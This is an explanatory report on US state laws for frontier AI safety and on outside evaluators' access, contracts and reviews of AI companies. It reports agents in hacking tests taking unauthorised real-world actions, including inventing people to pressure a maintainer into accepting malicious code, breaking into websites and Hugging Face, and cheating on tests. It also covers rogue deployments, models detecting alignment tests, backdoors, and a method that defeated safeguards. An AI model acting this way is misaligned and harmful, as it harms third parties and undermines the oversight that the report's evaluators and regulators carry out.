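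California's law doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators. The company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and a company that used none for a particular model could comply by saying so. The required summary doesn't have to name the evaluators or give the test conditions. Still, a company that doesn't explain its use of outsiders now faces a penalty in California. The Seoul commitments also called for companies to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", but there was no penalty for failing to do so.

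SB 53 covers a narrower range of risks than the voluntary commitments. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a company found that its model discriminates against job applicants, SB 53 would not require the company to report it.

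By contrast, the law defines deployment broadly. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If this law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the label "experimental" would probably not have excused Google from publishing a report at launch, because the public was already using the model. Whether an update requires a new report is more open to argument, because each company's own framework describes how it decides that a change is substantial enough.

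SB 53 does not require companies to publish reports on models that only they use. Instead, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements late in the process.

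New York's final text, which began as Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats most of this word for word but gives officials more power.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Public report on a new model** | Summaries of assessments, results and the extent of third-party involvement | The same |
| **Risk from internal use** | Confidential summaries, every three months or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Confidential summaries, every three months or on a schedule that the state office accepts |
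| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| **Power to require further disclosure** | No equivalent power | The office can write rules and consider extra reporting or publication requirements |

#### What companies may redact

Both laws let companies redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, the company must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it. That description is close to the specific flag that mattered so much in the example. The company must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version.

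The weak point is that the laws require summaries. A company that blacks out a paragraph in a full report has to explain the redaction, but one that leaves the same finding out of a short summary arguably hasn't redacted anything and doesn't have to explain the omission. The main limit in that case is the ban on false statements.

#### The ban on false statements

Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk a frontier model poses or how its developer handles that risk. A large developer is also banned from making such statements about whether it follows its own framework. Breaking the framework is a separate violation.

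These rules attach legal consequences to claims that a company was free not to make. No state law requires a large developer to have outsiders test whether its next model could help with biological weapons. But if its framework promises such a test, the company can face a penalty for skipping it, and another for falsely telling the public that the test took place. It can still withdraw the promise, but it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it. Under the older voluntary commitments, a company could stop a practice without announcing it, and outsiders might never notice.

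Selective publication could also count as misleading. Suppose a company runs three tests for biological risk and one gives an alarming result. The statement "our testing found no sign of serious risk" would be false. "Two tests found no sign of serious risk" would be literally true, but a court would have to decide whether leaving out the third test made it materially misleading.

The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception matters because evaluations are so uncertain. A company that dismissed an adverse result as a false alarm could often produce an expert who agreed. But without the exception, companies might publish as little as possible for fear that any honest opinion about risk could become a violation.

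Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and someone first has to discover the problem. Employees may be the most likely people to do so. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities. The Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, a significant loss when companies rely on contractors for part of their testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

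#### Is disclosure enough?

Both states ended up with weaker laws than their lawmakers had first proposed. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. California's lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For companies that spend billions on computing, the publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine of that size.

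The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California risks enforcing SB 53 only in egregious cases. It quoted the conclusion of the expert report commissioned by the state's governor that "transparency alone is insufficient". By contrast, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

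Bailey is right that a rule about disclosure stays useful longer than a rule about particular tests. But as the critics point out, the main weakness of a disclosure rule is that an official who reads a misleading summary may have no reason to doubt it.

Illinois has gone further with a 2026 law that has similar disclosure rules and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must receive unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer must then publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

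#### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act will bind companies in less than four weeks. New York has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act. The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

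Congress could still override both states' laws. The law firm Wiley observed in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the New York law is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

California's case against OpenAI will show how much legal weight safety claims carry. The title page of the complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Under the unfair-competition law, the state doesn't have to show that the statements concerned a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, so a company that makes a misleading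 claim about its testing in California may face a lawsuit even when the danger is well below that level.

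## What access and freedom do outside evaluators have?

Neither California's law nor New York's gives outsiders a right to test a model, so evaluators get whatever access a company agrees to give them. An evaluator may get weeks with a version that has no safeguards, or a few days with the finished product. Their contract with the company also determines what they can tell the public.

### From invitation to publication

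The company usually initiates an outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting outside experts to test its models. An evaluator can also propose a test.

The two sides then negotiate a contract. In an appendix on the state of the field in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues write that these negotiations are almost always confidential and handled case by case. Even regulators rarely see the terms.

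By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators the versions of a model that it intends to release, with deeper access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, outside teams received early snapshots and some of the company's own results. Those working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Where needed, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to rule out training on an evaluator's material, which could spoil the same test for later models.

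Practical problems can make the time for useful testing much shorter than the period of access. Brundage and colleagues list low query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of running, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. Some providers also switch to a weaker version of the model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator.

Finally, the evaluator drafts its findings and the company reviews them. OpenAI checks drafts for confidential material and factual errors, and often summarises the work in its system card. Some evaluators also publish longer reports, as METR and the security firm Irregular did for GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

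### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, though the terms for a particular evaluator may differ. Under these terms, evaluators can use their work in non-commercial research and academic publications if they disclose no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first.

Much depends on the definition of confidential information, which covers any OpenAI model that the public can't yet use on the planned publication date, along with its outputs and whatever the evaluator discovered by using it. The definition treats each version and snapshot separately. For example, an evaluator might test a helpful-only version in June and find that it can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. If OpenAI releases the model with safeguards in August, the June finding is still confidential on a plain reading, because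 the public never got the helpful-only version. OpenAI thus keeps the most control over results from the tests that best reveal what a model can do.

In another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times. In one excerpt, the contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by it might not be free to explain why its report omits something.

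OpenAI has a reasonable case for reviewing drafts. Evaluators need confidential information to do good work, and few companies would share it without protection. A mistaken claim that a model can help build a weapon could also do harm. But nothing in the excerpts limits OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval to secrecy and accuracy. Outsiders can read only the reports OpenAI approved, so they can't tell whether it refused any.

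OpenAI offers to pay outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, regardless of what they find, and some decline. But their findings might affect their future access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators rely on a company's goodwill to see its next model, which may discourage them from publishing something that would annoy the company.

### What companies want from outsiders

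The Frontier Model Forum has described its member companies' approach in a report on third-party assessments. It distinguishes three purposes.

- **Confirmation** means checking the company's own work. If a model falls just short of a danger threshold, an outsider might rerun the tests that decided it. An outsider might also examine whether a test measures the right thing, or whether the results support the company's conclusion.
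- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claims with different methods, which the outsider usually chooses. It includes attempts to break the safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation** means adding skills or labour that the company lacks. For example, biosecurity specialists might design a test for the company's own staff to use.

OpenAI's three types of external testing match these purposes fairly closely. In its "independent evaluations", outside teams apply their own methods. In a "methodology review", they assess OpenAI's methods and evidence. In "expert probing", specialists try out a model and fill in a survey about it.

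OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether a malicious user could make it reach the company's High threshold. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so over several weeks outsiders reviewed the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its procedure in response. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which makes this one of the better-documented reviews. Still, the Forum acknowledges that reviewing a method can't reveal mistakes that occur only when someone runs the test.

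Expert probing gives outsiders the least control. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used their answers as one input to its own assessment. The phrase "outside experts tested the model" could describe either this useful work or a study that METR designed and ran. The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. The Forum also allows a company's own employees to do some robustness testing if they are sufficiently independent of the internal teams that do the main assessments.

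The Forum and its critics disagree most about access. The Forum wants companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to have access comparable to that of a trusted engineer inside the company. The Forum's rule makes sense as a security measure, since each extra person with access adds a risk of leaks. But the company usually decides what is necessary, and evaluators may not realise that a document matters until they have read it.

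### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three main levels, each of which includes what the previous one allows.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and reads the answers. One well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because nobody can try every request. Black-box tests are especially unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a specific trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, an evaluator could send a million ordinary requests without seeing the behaviour.

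Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought in black-box access. It can show evaluators something the answers don't, and so change how they interpret a result. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't hiding its ability. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its chain of thought showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats this as a reason not to rely too heavily on the reassuring result.

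Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model arrives at an answer. It often includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or word fragment. If a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning its reply to a forbidden request with "Yes", an evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has only a 63% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1% from a single request. The method works less well for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words.

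Grey-box access can also let evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). This may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, so it gives a better estimate of the worst a determined attacker could do.

White-box access lets evaluators examine and alter a model's internal activity. They could look for signs that the model is holding back during a test, or disturb its internal state to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. Studies of openly available models suggest that this finds problems other methods miss. Charnock and colleagues know of no case in which outside evaluators have tried it on a company's closed model, so its value there has yet to be shown. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of model theft. A company can reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators send instructions to it.

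Evidence from outside the model, such as training records, source code, internal test reports and interviews with staff, can show whether the company tested a weaker version than it released, or ignored a result. Brundage and colleagues call access to this evidence "outside-the-box" access. Without it, an evaluator can judge the model but has to take the company's word for much of the rest. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which was of some use but barely a check.

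Terms such as "grey-box access" aren't standard. Brundage and colleagues classify access to the chain of thought as grey-box, and access to helpful-only models and fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A company that reports giving "grey-box access" could therefore mean that evaluators fine-tuned the model or only that they read its chain of thought.

Evaluators' access may also have improved recently. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's chain of thought, apart from a few limited trials. In May, OpenAI reported that METR and Apollo Research had used chain-of-thought access in its evaluations since GPT-5. These accounts can both be true, since OpenAI's covers only two evaluators at one company.

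### A week or a month

How much an evaluator can do depends on how long it has access. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

An evaluator with no early access has to use the commercial product with its safeguards in place. With one to three weeks of access, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. With 20 business days or more, it can adapt its methods to the model, fix faults and run enough trials to get more reliable statistics.

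Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the EU published the code and Sonnet 4.5 after. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information and time.

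| | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | Black-box, including early snapshots, helpful-only versions and the chain of thought | Topics in the training data, the product's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, and how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
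| **Level 2** | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Also detailed descriptions of the company's test methods and product settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| **Level 3** | Also internal activity and direct access to the filters | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Major advances, when the release decision depends on the results |

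By this standard, the Sonnet evaluators had too little time to meet even the lowest level, whatever else they received. Charnock and colleagues think that Level 1 is the minimum the code requires and that leading companies could offer Level 2 today, though they admit that the code is open to interpretation. Their case that Level 2 is already "the state of the art" is somewhat generous, because they combine things that companies have provided at different times and don't point to one engagement that included them all.

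Giving evaluators more time may delay a release, and the company's staff have to support them for longer. The model may also change during a month-long evaluation, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use. Deeper access can partly compensate for a shorter evaluation, since log-probabilities give precise estimates from fewer trials. Extra documents help less in a short evaluation because the evaluators may not have time to read them.

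Evaluators also need enough computing power. The UK AI Security Institute found that performance in its simulated hacking exercises improved by up to 59% when it raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the model, even with more weeks to test it. To avoid artificially low scores, OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding agent. Evaluators can still add their own methods, and probably should, because a test that relied entirely on the company's advice could repeat the company's mistakes.

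If every developer offered outside evaluators a month with every new model, the evaluators would have too few staff to accept every offer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

### Government testers

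Governments can bring classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks to evaluations, which private evaluators usually can't. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does most of this work with companies. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

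Three more companies signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI probably gets deeper access than most private evaluators. But the announcement doesn't list the evaluations or mention a minimum testing time or a duty to publish, so the public can learn that the government tested a company's models without learning what it found.

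In June, President Trump ordered officials to design another voluntary arrangement. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners". The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval.

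That period ends when the model is first released to selected partners, not at the public launch, so officials could see a model quite early. The 30 days are a maximum and contain about 21 business days, so the longest period in the American order is roughly equal to the usual minimum in the European code. A draft from May had proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) relays an account that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry. The order's test for covered models concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The private framework that the government and leading companies agreed on in August may be the arrangement the order called for.

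The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and publishes more about its methods than other government testers do, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that defeated the safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They had used Codex to build a tool that applied the method automatically, so the result showed what a skilled attacker could do rather than what a persistent customer might find by chance.

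Outside evaluators' access and freedom still depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary.

### Companies testing each other

Rival developers have the staff, computing power and test collections that most evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August.

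The exercise showed that competitors can agree on access and publish criticism of each other. But the models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release. A company might also hesitate to give a competitor an early look at its next product. Each partner in such an exchange also knows that the other will publish a report on it, which could encourage fairness or mutual restraint.

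### When an outside test escapes

In July 2026, two outside evaluators discovered that models had acted on the real internet during their hacking tests. Both tests used reduced safeguards.

The more serious case occurred at the UK institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had given the models internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

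At Irregular, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website.

OpenAI (2026) responded on 4 August by announcing a review of its approach to third-party testing, but no new restrictions. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also consider what to expect from evaluators on isolating and monitoring models, stopping tests and reporting incidents. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation.

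The incidents had already disrupted evaluators' work. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the British institute stopped all related tests and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. The institute now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access. It is also building finer network controls and live monitoring, and auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

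These are sensible precautions. The institute admits that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that some of its instructions wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But a large government body can afford live monitoring more easily than a non-profit with 20 employees. If companies make such controls a condition of access, smaller evaluators may lose the work or have to run their tests on the company's own systems. Real attackers also have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model would let them do.

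### Researchers without permission

Most people who probe AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product and can usually publish what they like because they have not signed a confidentiality clause.

Some tests work better when the company doesn't know which accounts belong to the researcher. One example is testing whether a company would notice someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts. If the company knows which accounts are the researcher's, it may treat them differently, and the researcher learns little. The researcher therefore has to behave like a real attacker, which can mean breaking the product's terms of use. The company could respond by closing the accounts or suing.

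Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. For example, a company could promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow set rules. Unconditional protection would be risky, since someone collecting jailbreaks to sell could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would limit protection to people who follow established good practice, and they want someone to be liable if a careless test causes harm.

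A company's promise also wouldn't bind prosecutors or the owners of other systems. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, with no exception for safety research. Breaking a chatbot's terms of use is not the same as breaking into a computer, but the July incidents show how a test of an AI agent can turn into both. The British institute could call on its own security team and worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to clean up afterwards, but a graduate student whose agent did the same thing would be in a much weaker position.

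Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Many conventional software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar programmes for AI, with payment based on a flaw's severity and clear expectations about how quickly the company will fix it. They accept that reports may start out private, but say findings should eventually become public so that the whole industry can improve. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a private report to one company doesn't protect the others' users unless somebody passes it on.

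## What have the most detailed outside reviews shown?

Researchers who use only public products can publish freely, but they can't see how a company tests its models or what it does with the results. METR has published the best-documented accounts of what outsiders find when a company lets them see this. Its listed work with AI companies goes back to March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. It takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

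In METR's early years, some people thought it was an auditor. METR replied that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Its access has become much deeper since then, but the confusion persists. In November, AP (2026) called it "an independent monitoring group", although METR sees only what companies agree to show it, and only for as long as they agree.

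### Checking a company's own argument

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of the risk reports it now publishes regularly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and an outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

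METR spent about ten weeks on the review. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the draft internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a past decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR also had permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

Much of the argument depended on facts that METR couldn't observe, so it asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist". For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers.

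METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for instance by penalising the model for writing about deception, because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had not inspected the training itself, so the correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate and revise its answer.

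METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed. Anthropic used its internal messaging system to ask for volunteers, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially different.

#### The check of the redactions

Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the removed text was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

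The cuts were small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers know the rest of the text is complete. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the cuts: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets.

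The only redactions that mattered to METR's own conclusions concerned estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shown METR, but METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates. An outside reviewer who sees the redacted passages can confirm that they are what the company says and that they support the conclusion, but not that the figures in them are correct.

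METR agreed that the risk was low. A draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the problems. One of the three significant problems was that Anthropic had been too confident that its alignment tests would work even if the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but changed nothing.

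#### A disagreement and a lighter review

METR has also published an unfavourable review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) released its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Anthropic continued to work with METR after the criticism and gave it much deeper access three months later.

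*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a less detailed assessment of part of the August 2026 report. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on a company's own report can find gaps in its argument, but they have little chance of discovering that evidence is wrong or that the company left something out.

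### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, covered companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their research was moving.

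METR examined whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face that July. This broadly fits METR's warning, although the agents were cheating on a test, which is not quite what METR had described.

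Each company first received a private report and decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Because all four companies took part, METR could also include non-public information in general statements about the industry without identifying which company it came from.

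METR had more editorial freedom here than before, but a company could still have avoided criticism by reading an unfavourable private report and then withdrawing. Any company could leave the project until it approved its information for publication, and METR would not have disclosed that the company had taken part. The four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and left.

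METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected such decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn something about the industry's risk from this report, but not which of the four companies was managing it worst.

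### Tests before release

When METR tests a model before release, it produces its own evidence, so it should depend less on the company's word. In 2026 this became harder because models were too capable for the tests to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had made poor choices in a more open-ended task.

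METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later that month had a different problem. METR usually reports a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, so its time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
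|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

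OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes that it considered a problem. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

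By September, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, its main evidence had become what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also relied on its background knowledge of earlier models, and added a few tests of its own. This was a reasonable response to tests that no longer set a limit, but it means that an "independent evaluation" can be largely an independent reading of the company's data.

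Three weeks later METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had access to the model for ten business days, half of what the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, and tested it on five tasks. As with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

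METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no such doubling and that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR's and Anthropic's statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could easily conclude that an outsider had checked the threshold.

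### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

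The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They could examine seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents received, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. They also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

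The investigation was quick, which was both a strength and a weakness. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

The return visits led the investigators to substantially revise their report. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check how complete the records now were, the investigators took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the agent that had written each. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. One error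 they corrected was mistaking an agent's name, which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase of a project.

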